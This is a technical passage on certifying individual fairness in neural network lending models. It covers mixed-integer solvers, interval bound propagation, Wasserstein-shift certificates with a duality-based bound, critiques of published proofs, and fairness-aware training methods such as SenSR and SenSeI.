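Mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers, can give a nearly exact answer. For each ReLU whose sign is uncertain, the lender adds a 0-or-1 variable to record the sign. A solver then searches the combinations of signs. It can discard many at once if a rough bound shows that none would exceed the largest difference found so far.

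Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, used this method for global individual fairness, in which both members of the pair can be anyone. Their networks end in a sigmoid, a curved function that turns the final total into a probability. They enclosed the curve between two chains of straight lines, with an error of only about 0.00001 at 32 grid points. To bound the violation around one applicant, a lender can fix that applicant as one member of the pair and let the solver vary only the other.

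The solver maintains an upper and a lower bound as it runs, so the lender can stop it at any time and use the upper bound as a certificate. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds. Their main experiments used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, trained without the sensitive features. At a similarity radius of 0.25, the upper bound was above 0.5 for every network. A true difference that large would put two similar people on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5.

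They also tested networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, and the solver still produced informative bounds in three minutes. The bounds rose with the size of the network, most likely because the solver had less time to tighten them. Wicker and colleagues write that global certification methods can handle only a few dozen hidden neurons. That limit seems too pessimistic for certifying a finished network. It fits training better, because the solver then has to run again for every person in every batch.

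Khedr and Shoukry (2023, *CertiFair*) turn the search for a pair of similar people who get different decisions into a check on a single network. They place two copies of the model side by side, give each copy one member of the pair, and add an output that is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. A standard verifier either proves that this output is always 0 or finds such a pair. Two people count as similar if each feature differs by no more than its own limit. The main networks had two layers of 20 or 30 neurons, and training took less than 20 minutes even for larger ones. The verifier has to run separately for every combination of values of the categorical features, such as occupation and marital status, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of these features.

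A check around known people can reveal little about everyone else. In one experiment, they trained a network on census data to be fair near the training examples, and the verifier found no violation around any of them. When it searched the whole input space, it found only 66% of the combinations of categories free of violations. The two results measure different things, since a single unfair pair is enough to fail a whole combination, but the local result alone would still have made the model look fairer than it was.

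Time is the main obstacle to using a solver routinely. At three minutes per person, checking 1,000 applicants one after another would take 50 hours. A certificate for a whole population needs bounds at many radii around each person, which would take longer still.

### Putting similar people in a box

Wicker and colleagues avoid the solver by enclosing the people similar to an applicant in a box, which gives each feature its own range. They then calculate a range that contains the score of every point in the box.

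In terms of Σ, the fair metric's matrix of weights, their box theorem says that everyone within fair distance δ of x lies in the box

xᵢ ± δ × √(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ for each feature i,

where (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of Σ. To prove it, they find the similar person who is furthest from x along each feature. The box is therefore the smallest one that works, if features can take any value.

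The loan metric has weights of 1 and 0.01, so its inverse has 1 and 100 on the diagonal. The square roots of these entries are 1 and 10, so with δ = 0.05 the box extends 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 either way in income and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 either way in the index.

Interval bound propagation then passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. It describes each range by its centre and its half-width:

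1. To get a neuron's new centre, multiply the incoming centres by the weights, add them up, and add the neuron's constant term.
2. To get its new half-width, multiply the incoming half-widths by the weights without their signs, and add them up.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the resulting range.

The true total always lies in the calculated range, so the final range contains every score the model can give to someone in the box. Calculating the ranges takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

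Suppose a model's score is 0.6 × income + 0.1 × index, and an applicant has an income score of 0.5 and an index of 0.5. The applicant's score is 0.35. This model is simple enough to find the exact violation by hand:

0.05 × √(0.6² + (0.1 × 10)²) = 0.058.

The worst-treated pair consists of the applicant and someone with about 0.026 more income and 0.43 more index, or the same amounts less.

In the box, the largest deviation from the applicant's score is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.08, at the corner where both features are at their highest. The person at that corner is at fair distance 0.071 from the applicant, so the two are not similar under the metric. Including people like this raises the bound from 0.058 to 0.08.

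Interval bound propagation gives a range of scores from 0.27 to 0.43, and Wicker and colleagues use its width, 0.16, as the certificate. This bound is valid, but it compares two opposite corners of the box, neither of which is the applicant. A lender could instead measure the distance from the applicant's score to each end of the range and take the larger one. That gives 0.08, which is equally valid and requires no extra work.

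The box also causes a problem for lower bounds. Wicker and colleagues search it with gradient steps for the person whose score differs most from the applicant's, and call the difference a valid lower bound on the violation. In the loan example, a good search would reach the corner and return 0.08, which is above the true violation of 0.058. A valid lower bound has to come from someone similar to the applicant, so the search should stay within the fair distance δ.

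As the number of features grows, the set of similar people fills less of the box. If the metric weights each feature separately, the set fills 79% of the box for two features, 0.25% for ten and about one part in 40 million for twenty. Wicker and colleagues warn that such a box may impose too strict a requirement. However, the effect on the certificate is smaller than these volumes suggest. For a linear score and a metric of this kind with m features, the largest deviation in the box is at most √m times the exact violation, or 3.2 times for ten features and 4.5 times for twenty.

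### A fair model with a bad certificate

Interval bound propagation can lose much more than the box does. Consider a network with two neurons whose score is

ReLU(income + index) − ReLU(index).

Suppose the box covers incomes from 0.45 to 0.55 and neighbourhood indices from 0 to 1. Neither total is ever negative in this box, so the ReLUs change nothing and the index cancels out. The score equals the applicant's income, so it runs from 0.45 to 0.55, a width of 0.1.

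The interval method gives the first neuron a range from 0.45 to 1.55 and the second a range from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is then 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, and the highest is 1.55 − 0 = 1.55. The width is 2.1, which is 21 times the true width and useless for a score between 0 and 1. No applicant can reach the lowest value, because the same index would have to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. A bad certificate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unfair.

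Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a similar example with a small network. The interval method gives a lower bound of −1.8 on the output, which would require two neurons to reach 14 at the same time. No input can do this, and the true minimum is −0.6.

One common remedy is to split the box. If the lender divides the index range in the two-neuron example into ten equal parts and treats each separately, the width falls from 2.1 to 0.3. With 100 parts it falls to 0.12. This works well for one feature, but splitting each of ten features into ten parts would produce ten billion boxes. The other common remedy is to keep a formula for each neuron, not only a range. A method that records the first neuron as "income + index" and the second as "index" can subtract one from the other and get the exact width, 0.1. A mixed-integer solver would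 also find this answer immediately, since neither neuron changes sign anywhere in the box.

Real networks can produce certificates as uninformative as the one in the example. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on census data, removing only the sensitive feature. The average certified violation was 0.999 for income, 0.891 for employment and 1.000 for health coverage, where 1 is the maximum. One cannot tell from these figures alone whether the networks were very unfair or the bounds were very loose. Including the interval bound in the training loss can lower these figures considerably.

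A lender can run the interval method for everyone and use a solver only for people whose certificates are too high. If the solver takes three minutes per person and 80 out of 1,000 people need it, it runs for four hours instead of 50.

### When the metric ignores a direction

The box formula uses the inverse of Σ, so it works only if the metric gives some weight to every direction in which people can differ. As the weight on a feature falls towards zero, the box grows without limit along that feature. If the metric ignores the index, the box has to cover every index from 0 to 1.

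Ignoring a single feature causes little trouble because its range is usually known, but a metric that ignores a combination of features is harder to handle. In the earlier regression example, the lender ignored the direction in which the index rises by 2 for every 1 that income rises, so similar people lie in a narrow diagonal strip. For an applicant in the middle of both scales, the smallest box around that strip covers every index and incomes from about 0.19 to 0.81. The box includes someone with an income of 0.8 and an index of 0, whose fair distance from the applicant is 0.49, almost ten times the radius.

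This hurts models that follow the metric closely. Suppose the score is 0.5 + 0.4 × income − 0.2 × index. Moving along the direction the metric ignores leaves this score unchanged, as it should, and the true violation is 0.022. But in the box, income and index can change independently, so the largest deviation is 0.22.

Measuring movement along the metric's own axes avoids the problem. Here, one axis follows the ignored direction, and the other is perpendicular to it. Movement along the first does not affect the score, and movement along the second is at most 0.05, so the bound is again 0.022. Benussi and colleagues use these axes in their solver. A lender could do the same with interval bound propagation by rewriting the network's first layer in terms of these axes.

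An appendix to the paper by Wicker and colleagues defines the matrix S incorrectly. Their metric uses the inverse of S, and their box takes its widths from the diagonal of S. They define S as the projection that removes the sensitive directions, but a projection that removes anything has no inverse, so the metric they describe doesn't exist. Using this projection in the box formula would also give a purely sensitive feature a side of length zero. The box would hold sex fixed, for example, when the check is meant to let it vary. The projection should instead be the matrix of weights, Σ, as it is in the work of Benussi and colleagues.

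The printed formulas do not establish what the experiments computed, so anyone relying on the certified figures, including the census results mentioned earlier, should first check which box the released code uses.

### Newer verifiers

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) combines splitting with formulas. It treats two people as similar only if they match in everything except one protected attribute, and it compares yes-or-no decisions. For a group of applicants, the method calculates one range of outputs with the attribute set to "female" and another with it set to "male". If both ranges lead to the same decision, the method certifies every pair in the group as fair. If they lead to opposite decisions, every pair is unfair. Otherwise, the method splits the group and tries again.

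In one example, a hiring model uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. These inputs give 30 pairs of a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. The first calculation is inconclusive. The method then splits the pairs by interview score and certifies the 12 with a score of 4 or 5, which are 40% of the total. After another split, it certifies the six pairs with a score of 3.

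Kim and colleagues report that their method often finishes in seconds. Fairify, an earlier tool that encodes the network exactly as logical formulas, often reached its 30-minute limit having certified little or nothing. Kim and colleagues' method also gives a proven minimum for the share of possible inputs that the model treats fairly, which is more informative than a pass or fail. However, this share counts every possible input equally, so a model could be fair for 80% of inputs and still be unfair to most actual applicants if they are concentrated in the remaining 20%.

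Kim and colleagues found that a leading robustness verifier, which checks whether small changes to an input leave the decision unchanged, was not effective for this task. Applying such a tool to the entire input space amounts to trying to prove that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful model. This problem doesn't arise in a check around one applicant, because there the lender does want to prove that everyone in a small region gets nearly the same score.

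Verification across the whole input space often ends without a proof. *Correct-By-Construction* cites an earlier study of 25 classifiers, in which the verifier found violations in 19 and reached no conclusion on the other six. The paper therefore begins with a network whose weights are random and close to zero, which is useless for prediction but relatively easy to verify as fair. It then trains the network with updates designed to preserve that fairness, so the finished model needs no separate proof.

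Ma and colleagues repair existing networks instead. They choose 100 people from the training data and adjust the network to shrink the ranges that the interval method calculates for people similar to those 100. They then use a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that gives each of the 100 the same decision as everyone similar to them. Like the bound on the worst population, this step uses a form of duality, which introduces extra variables. Any permitted choice of these variables gives a valid bound on the output, so the solver can choose them and the new weights together.

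They tested the method on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Before repair, an average of 9.2% of the chosen people had someone similar who received a different decision. Repair took an average of 18 seconds, eliminated all of these cases, and reduced average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The hardest case was age in a dataset on reoffending, where 42% of the chosen people were affected before repair. Repair brought this to zero and reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 70.3%. Two rival methods left some violations and reduced accuracy further, to 65.4% and 63.2%.

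The proof covers only the 100 chosen people and those similar to them. Across the full datasets, the average share of people affected fell from 10.6% to 0.43%, compared with 3.0% for the best competing method. This is strong evidence that the repair carries over to other people, but not a guarantee.

### Guarantees from sampling

Sampling can provide a weaker guarantee for models too large for these methods. Randomized smoothing, for example, replaces a model's score with its average over many randomly altered copies of the applicant. Wicker and colleagues mention two earlier projects that adapted it to individual fairness, and describe the resulting statistical guarantees as much weaker than those from mixed-integer programming.

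Suppose the lender adds normally distributed noise to both features, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for income and 2.5 for the index, to match the loan metric. For two applicants at fair distance 0.05, the distributions of altered copies overlap by about 92%. If the model's scores lie between 0 and 1, the applicants' average scores over these copies can differ by at most 0.08. This holds for any model that can score the altered copies, however large it is.

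The lender would have to use the average score for actual decisions, since the guarantee doesn't cover the original score. Noise of 0.25 is also large for incomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and would probably make the score less accurate. The lender can only estimate the average, but with 10,000 copies, the estimate is within about 0.014 of the true average with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality.

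Large language models are far bigger than any of the networks in these experiments, and their input is text, to which an auditor cannot simply add numerical noise. But an auditor can list versions of an application that should get the same decision, such as one letter with each of 50 names, and test them all. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, this check is exact for that list, whatever the model's size.

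If a list is too long to try in full, the auditor can test a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen versions all get the same decision as the original, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the versions on the list would get a different one. This limits how common violations are, but not how severe they can be. A sample of this size can also miss rare violations: if one version in 10,000 gets a different decision, it will miss it about 74% of the time. Khedr and Shoukry similarly note that a sampling method for group fairness works on big networks but provides no worst-case proof.

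## Bounding the unfairness of the worst shifted population

The interval method bounds the violation around one applicant whose features the lender knows. A guarantee for next year's population must also cover people whose features match nobody in the sample. To cover these people, Wicker and colleagues extend the method by calculating two numbers, intended as lower and upper bounds on the worst average violation in the Wasserstein ball. The idea behind the upper bound is sound, but the published proofs have gaps that a lender must close before treating it as a certificate.

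### Searching for a bad population

Let φᵢ be a change to applicant i's features and ‖φᵢ‖ its length, measured with an ordinary distance. Wicker and colleagues look for the

largest average of v(xᵢ + φᵢ), where the average of ‖φᵢ‖ᵖ is at most γᵖ.

Finding it exactly is NP-hard even with one applicant, so they approach it from both sides.

For the lower bound, the algorithm starts with random moves of the applicants that fit the budget and improves them by gradient ascent. At each step, it searches for someone similar to the moved applicant who gets a very different score, then adjusts the move to increase the difference. If the moves exceed the budget, a projection step brings them back within it. The lender can stop at any time, because any moves within the budget produce a population that the guarantee has to cover. However, the similar person must be within fair distance δ of the moved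 applicant, and searching the whole box does not ensure this.

A lower bound on the worst-case violation can show that a model fails a fairness requirement, but not that it meets one. If the lender has promised an average violation of at most 0.1 for every population in the ball, and the search finds one with 0.15, the promise is false.

### A wider box for each applicant

For the upper bound, Wicker and colleagues consider only how far each applicant moves, not in which direction. They give applicant i a radius rᵢ, build the box for a similarity radius of δ + rᵢ instead of δ, and run the interval method on it. Let Bᵢ(rᵢ) be the width of the resulting range of scores. The upper bound is the

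largest average of Bᵢ(rᵢ), where the average of rᵢᵖ is at most γᵖ.

The search now involves one number per applicant instead of every feature of every applicant.

The wider box has to contain the moved applicant and everyone similar to them. If it does, their scores all lie in the calculated range, so no two can differ by more than its width. An applicant who moves by r is at distance r from the original features, and anyone similar is within δ of the moved applicant, so by the triangle inequality they are all within δ + r of the original features.

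The lender needs the full width of the range to bound the violation for an applicant who moves. For an applicant who doesn't move, the distance from their own score to the further end of the range is enough, which can halve the bound. This smaller bound can fail after a move. For example, an applicant might score 0.5 originally and 0.4 after moving, while someone similar to the moved applicant scores 0.6. Both new scores are within 0.1 of the original, but the violation at the new position is 0.2.

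The triangle inequality also requires a single distance, but Wicker and colleagues measure movement with an ordinary distance and similarity with the fair metric. Their proof does not mention this, and at this step it cites the theorem it is proving, presumably a numbering error. The step is valid if the fair distance between two people never exceeds the ordinary distance. The loan metric meets this condition because its weights, 1 and 0.01, are both at most 1.

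With other metrics, the box can leave out the moved applicant. The paper's appendix describes one, not used in the experiments, that weights each feature by 1 divided by the size of its correlation with the sensitive attribute. A correlation of 0.25 gives a weight of 4, so with a squared metric, a move of 0.1 in that feature is a fair distance of 0.2. With δ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the box extends only 0.15/√4 = 0.075 along the feature, so it excludes an applicant who moved by 0.1. The incorrect matrix in the same appendix would hold sex fixed however large r is, so the certificate would not cover any change in the share of women.

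A simple correction works for every metric that has a finite box. A move of ordinary length r changes no single feature by more than r, so the lender can build the usual box for δ and then extend each side by r. For the loan metric with r = 0.1, this gives ±0.15 in income and ±0.6 in the neighbourhood index, a smaller box than the published formula's ±0.15 and ±1.5. Alternatively, the lender can measure movement with the fair metric itself, as Ehyaei and colleagues do for their loss guarantee. The two distances then agree, but changes that the metric ignores count as no movement, so γ no longer limits them.

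### Sharing out the budget

Any moves within the budget give a valid lower bound, but an upper bound is valid only if it assumes the worst way of sharing the budget. In the earlier duality example, four applicants are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 short of a threshold where the violation jumps from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.2 and p = 1. Suppose the bounds for each person are exact, so that Bᵢ(r) is 0 until r reaches the applicant's distance from the threshold and 1 from there on. If all four get a radius of 0.2, only the nearest can cross, and the average is 0.25, well below the true worst average of 0.583.

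*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves in general that giving every record the same radius yields only a lower bound on the worst average loss. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) similarly notes that certificates for individual inputs do not cover shifts that move some inputs further than others. A lender who certifies every applicant at radius γ and averages the results has therefore not certified every population in the ball.

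Wicker and colleagues argue that a standard algorithm will find the worst sharing. No Bᵢ falls as its radius grows, because a bigger box never gives a narrower range. A function of one variable that never falls is quasi-convex, meaning that its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. From this they conclude that the whole problem is quasi-convex, and they cite a convergence theorem for such problems.

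The conclusion does not follow, because a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Suppose two applicants share a total budget of 1, and an applicant who receives r has the bound √r. The average bound is 0.5 when either applicant receives the whole budget, but rises to 0.707 when they split it equally.

Quasi-convexity would not help here anyway. *Convergence Rates of Subgradient Methods for Quasi-convex Optimization Problems* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves the cited theorem for finding a minimum, but the certificate needs a maximum. Suppose the first applicant's bound is r² and the second's is r²/2, again with a total budget of 1. The average is now convex, and therefore quasi-convex. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the first applicant gets the whole budget. But if the search starts by giving the second applicant more than two thirds of the budget, the gradient is larger for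 the second applicant at every step. A search with small steps then ends at 0.25, half the correct value, and no small change to the radii improves on it.

No method is likely to find the exact maximum quickly in every case. *Convexification of a Separable Function over a Polyhedral Ground Set* (2025) shows that optimizing a sum of simple one-variable functions is NP-hard even under a single linear constraint. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. The same difficulty can arise here when the best use of the budget requires finding a group of applicants whose distances from a threshold add up to exactly nγ.

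Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, criticise the common inference that a model is robust because an attack failed to find a counterexample. Treating the result of this search as a certificate would repeat the mistake, since the algorithm may have missed a worse sharing.

### Fifteen test runs

Wicker and colleagues tested their algorithm on 15 combinations of training method and census task, comparing its result with a numerical optimum for 50 people at a time. To find the optimum, they calculated each person's bound at 500 radii between 0 and 2.4 and then, they say, tried every assignment of radii that fitted the budget. More than 10⁷⁰ assignments fit, so they must have used a shortcut they do not describe.

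Six of the 15 runs ended below the numerical optimum, four by less than 0.01, one by 0.014 and one by 0.033. The optimum averaged about 0.3, and Wicker and colleagues consider errors of around 0.01 acceptable. That is reasonable for an estimate, but any shortfall in a certificate means that the reported number is lower than the method can prove, and an error of unknown size cannot simply be added back.

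The other nine runs ended above the supposed maximum, one of them by 0.113. A coarse grid of radii can explain some of this, but a large excess suggests that the numerical optimum was too low or that the run exceeded its budget. If the optimum was too low, the six shortfalls were larger than reported.

The table's signs may also be wrong. According to the text, one run on the income task, for the network trained to be fair around sampled individuals, finished slightly below the optimum, but the table lists it as 0.008 above. If the table's signs are reversed, nine runs fell short, the worst by 0.113. The text and the table could also be describing separate runs. Either way, the experiment does not show that the algorithm reliably finds the maximum.

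### Populations that split a record

Even the exact maximum of Wicker and colleagues' formula is below the true worst average in the four-applicant example. With a total budget of 0.8, the maximum is 0.5 and the true worst average is 0.583. Reaching 0.583 requires splitting the third record, but the formula gives each record only one new position.

The paper's appendix contains two proofs that moving whole records is enough. One assumes that the shifted population also consists of n equally weighted people, which already rules out split records.

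The other proof, which they call general, uses the furthest distance that any part of each record moves. It shows that the Wasserstein distance is at most a total calculated from these furthest distances, then concludes that the total must fit within the budget. That does not follow, because the Wasserstein distance can be below γ when its upper bound is not. In the worst population of the example, the furthest distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 1.2, which exceeds the budget of 0.8 even though the population is inside the ball.

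The same proof matches each new person with the nearest observed one, ignoring the requirement that each record supply exactly its own share of the new population. Under that matching, the distance for turning all four applicants into copies of the first would be zero, while the actual Wasserstein distance is 0.35.

The error from moving whole records is at most 1/n, which is 0.001 for the 1,000 people in the main experiments and 0.02 for the 50 in the test runs. A lender who has the exact maximum can therefore add 1/n to it to get a valid certificate.

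The 1/n limit reflects a more general result. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, study sums of non-convex functions whose variables share a few constraints. They compare the best value of the sum with the best value after replacing each function by its convex envelope, the closest convex function that never exceeds it. With a single shared constraint, the difference is at most the largest gap between any one function and its envelope, however many functions there are. In an average over n people, that gap is divided by n. They also give an example with step functions in which the difference comes arbitrarily close to this bound, so it cannot be improved in general.

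*Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) shows that there is no error when the loss has limited curvature, the budget is on squared distances, and the radius is small enough. The penalty for moving a record then outweighs the curvature, so each record has a single best position and there is no reason to split it. A lender can't rely on this result for the shift guarantee, because the violation has kinks for a ReLU network and jumps for a yes-or-no model.

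### An exact search

Wicker and colleagues mention branch and bound as a slower alternative that needs no continuity assumption. The method divides the ways to split the budget into groups, calculates an upper bound for each group, and discards any group whose bound is no higher than the best value found so far. The bounds are easy to calculate because Bᵢ is highest at the largest radius the group allows.

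In the four-applicant example, one division is enough. If the third applicant gets at least 0.6, at most 0.2 remains, which is enough only for the first applicant, so the average is at most 0.5. If the third applicant gets less, only the first two can cross, and the average is again at most 0.5. The maximum is therefore exactly 0.5, and adding 1/4 for split records gives a valid certificate of 0.75.

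With 1,000 applicants, the number of groups can be enormous. *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) notes that this kind of search relies on convex approximations that are tight and quick to compute. The lender can stop the search early and use the highest upper bound among the remaining groups. This bound is valid but may be loose.

Dynamic programming is more predictable. It processes the applicants one at a time and records the highest total achievable for each amount of budget used so far. For the 50 people and 500 radii in the test runs with p = 1, this would take about 13 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. To cover radii that fall between grid points, the lender can count the lower grid point against the budget for each applicant but use the bound at the higher one.

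### A certificate for any multiplier

Duality offers a simpler solution, because it avoids having to find the worst sharing at all. For each applicant and any multiplier λ of at least 0, define

Mᵢ(λ) = the largest value of Bᵢ(r) − λrᵖ over all radii r ≥ 0.

Then for every population P within γ of the sample,

average of v in P ≤ λγᵖ + average of Mᵢ(λ) over the sample.

The proof adds one step to weak duality. If an applicant moves a distance r to a new position x′, the violation there is at most Bᵢ(r). So Mᵢ(λ) is at least as large as the exact penalized maximum mᵢ(λ), and replacing mᵢ with something larger keeps the bound valid. Weak duality already allows for split records, so the bound doesn't need an added 1/n. The inequality is derived from these two known ingredients and is not a published method of Wicker and colleagues, though several published certificates come close to it.

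In the example, λ = 2.5 gives a bound of 0.625, and the best choice, λ = 1.667, again gives 0.583. A poor choice of λ loosens the certificate but leaves it valid, whereas equal radii gave 0.25, less than half the true value.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced radii, starting from 0.
2. For each applicant and each radius, extend the box and use the interval method to find Bᵢ.
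3. For a given λ, take each pair of neighbouring radii, subtract λ times the lower radius to the power p from the bound at the higher one, and keep the largest result as Mᵢ.
4. Average these over the sample, add λγᵖ, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of λ, keeping the lowest total.

Step 3 takes the bound and the penalty from different radii so that no value between two grid points can exceed the result. With p = 1, this raises the certificate by at most λ times the spacing. For the four applicants with λ = 1.667, a spacing of 0.1 gives a certificate of 0.708, and 0.01 gives 0.596. Since violations cannot exceed 1, the grid can stop at r = 1/λ. With 1,000 applicants and 100 radii, the work roughly equals running the model 200,000 times. The lender can reuse the bounds for every λ and γ.

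The lender loses very little by not solving the sharing problem exactly. By Udell and Boyd's result, the lowest dual value is at most 1/n above the exact maximum, which is the best answer branch and bound could give. For 1,000 applicants, that gap is at most 0.001 before adding the correction for split records.

Fixing λ in advance also makes sampling error easier to handle. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent terms, but when an algorithm chooses all the radii together, each applicant's term depends on everyone else in the sample. With λ fixed, Mᵢ depends only on applicant i and always lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies. If the sample has 1,000 people who were not in the training data, adding 0.039 to the certificate makes it cover every population within γ of the one they came from, with 95% confidence. To pick the best of 20 values of λ on the same sample,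 the lender would add 0.055 instead.

### Similar certificates

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) is the closest published work and uses the same formula, with a loss in place of the violation. The hard part is computing the penalized worst loss for each person, because the computed value must be either exact or too high. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) notes that this is a complex maximization and requires a sufficiently smooth model. Interval bounds don't require smoothness, since they hold for networks with kinks and don't depend on a gradient search.

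Gokavarapu and colleagues use a verifier to bound how fast the loss can change. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst average loss in a ball with p = 1 is at most the ordinary average plus Lγ. The dual formula gives the same kind of bound when no Bᵢ rises by more than L per unit of distance, because the best radius is zero when λ = L. But the limit L has to hold everywhere, and *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* warns that such constants become extremely large for deep networks. In the four-applicant example, no finite L exists because the violation jumps.

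Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound risk under a Wasserstein budget with two terms, one that grows with a chosen radius and one that shrinks. A similar fairness bound needs only one interval calculation per applicant. With p = 1, at most a share γ/r of the population can move further than r, so the worst average violation is at most the average of Bᵢ(r) plus γ/r. With γ = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the second term is 0.05. For the four applicants, where γ is 0.2, the bound is tightest at a radius just under 0.4. Only the nearest applicant can cross within that radius, so the bound is about 0.25 + 0.2/0.4 = 0.75, compared with 0.583 from the dual formula.

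### What the wider boxes add

The remaining weakness is that the wider box used to bound each person's unfairness contains people who are not similar to each other, so the interval method counts some legitimate differences as unfairness. Suppose a model's score equals the income score and similar people differ by at most 0.05. The true violation is then 0.05 for everyone, wherever they move. But the box for a radius r covers incomes within 0.05 + r on either side, so its width is 0.1 + 2r. With p = 1 and γ = 0.1, the certificate is 0.3, six times the true worst average, even though the interval method makes no error on this model. Part of the excess comes from using income.

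Wicker and colleagues found that the gap between their two bounds grew with γ. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, it reached almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2. They attribute the gap to the over-approximation in their upper bound.

The lender can reduce this effect by using many small boxes to cover the places an applicant might move to, then taking the largest width. In the income example, boxes that each allow for 0.01 of movement lower the certificate from 0.3 to 0.11. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features.

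Comparing two copies of the model directly works better, as Khedr and Shoukry do when they search for unfair pairs. A method that keeps a formula for the difference between two people's scores would give 0.05 at every radius, because the difference depends only on the gap between their incomes. With λ = 0, the certificate would then be 0.05 whatever the value of γ. The dual formula works with bounds from any valid method, so the lender can use a slower verifier for the applicants with the largest Mᵢ and the interval method for the rest.

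For every choice of λ, the certificate is at least as large as the average bound at r = 0, where nobody moves. In Wicker and colleagues' experiments, the interval method put that average at 0.89 or higher for the ordinary census networks, so a lender who relies on this method has to change how the network is trained to get a lower certificate.

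## Training a model that can be certified

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce prediction error but does nothing to keep the interval bounds narrow. The interval method drops the signs of the weights, so it doesn't account for effects that cancel each other out for real applicants.

Suppose a network takes ten features and has two layers of 256 neurons. Its weights are ±0.3 in the first layer and ±0.05 after that, with random signs, and the box extends 0.05 either way in each feature. If every ReLU leaves its total unchanged, the range's half-width is 10 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.15 after the first layer, 256 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 1.92 after the second, and 256 × 1.92 × 0.05 = 24.6 at the output. A sigmoid turns a range that wide into probabilities from almost 0 to almost 1, so the certificate is useless. Yet even for the worst person in the box, the final total typically changes by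 only about 0.08, and the probability by at most 0.02. A trained network's weights are not random, so their effects may cancel less completely.

### Training on the worst comparable people

A developer can start by training on the people a model treats worst. Yurochkin and colleagues call their version sensitive subspace robustness, or SenSR. It trains for the loss guarantee, and each round has four steps:

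1. Draw a batch of people from the training data.
2. For each person, keep the outcome fixed and use gradient steps to look for the features that maximize the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance moved.
3. Raise λ if the average squared distance is above γ, and lower it if the average is below γ.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss at the new features.

Suppose the score is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × index, and the loss is the difference between score and outcome. Two applicants each have 0.5 for both income and index, but one repaid and the other defaulted. This pair has no effect on ordinary training, because any change that reduces the loss for one applicant increases it equally for the other.

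With the loan metric and λ = 50, SenSR lowers the index of the applicant who repaid to 0.1 and raises the defaulter's to 0.9, while changing their incomes by only 0.006. Both moves increase the loss. The update in step 4 then reduces the weight on the index and leaves the weight on income almost unchanged. Each applicant moved a squared fair distance of 0.0016. If γ is 0.0025, which is more than this, λ falls and the next search moves the applicants further.

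In the experiments with names and sentiment, SenSR with the metric based on baby names cut the gap between male and female names from 5.59 to 0.19, and accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. Without this search, ordinary training left a gap of 1.99 even after the sensitive directions were deleted from the data. Robust training with an ordinary distance, which does not single out names, left a gap of 1.42. On census data, SenSR raised the share of people who got the same prediction for every combination of recorded gender and race from 86.5% to 98.4%.

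Yurochkin and colleagues also prove that if some choice of weights has a worst average loss of at most ε, SenSR produces a model whose worst average loss exceeds its ordinary loss by at most ε plus twice a sampling error. They assume that training finds the best possible weights, but gradient methods are not guaranteed to find them for a neural network.

SenSR also does little to help an interval certificate. It corrects the bad cases that its search finds, but a network can handle all of those cases well and still have large weights whose effects cancel. Interval bounds don't account for that cancellation, so they can remain loose.

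### A separate penalty for unequal treatment

Yurochkin and Sun leave the ordinary loss alone and add a penalty for differences in output. Their method, sensitive set invariance or SenSeI, trains for the counterpart guarantee:

1. Draw a batch of people.
2. For each person, look for the counterpart that maximizes the difference in output minus λ times the fair distance.
3. Adjust λ by the same rule as SenSR, with δ as the limit on the average distance.
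4. Adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on the original people plus ρ times the average difference in output.

The developer chooses ρ, the weight on the penalty. In the earlier example, half the applicants have an income score of 0.9 and repay, and the other half have 0.1 and default. Let the model's score be 0.5 + s × (income − 0.5), where the slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. The average loss is 0.5 − 0.4s. With δ = 0.05, the worst average difference is 0.05s, so training minimizes 0.5 − 0.4s + 0.05ρs. The best slope is 1 when ρ is below 8 and 0 when ρ is above 8, and a slope of 0 gives everyone a score of 0.5. Real data usually give a more gradual trade-off, but a large enough ρ can still produce a model that gives everyone the same score.

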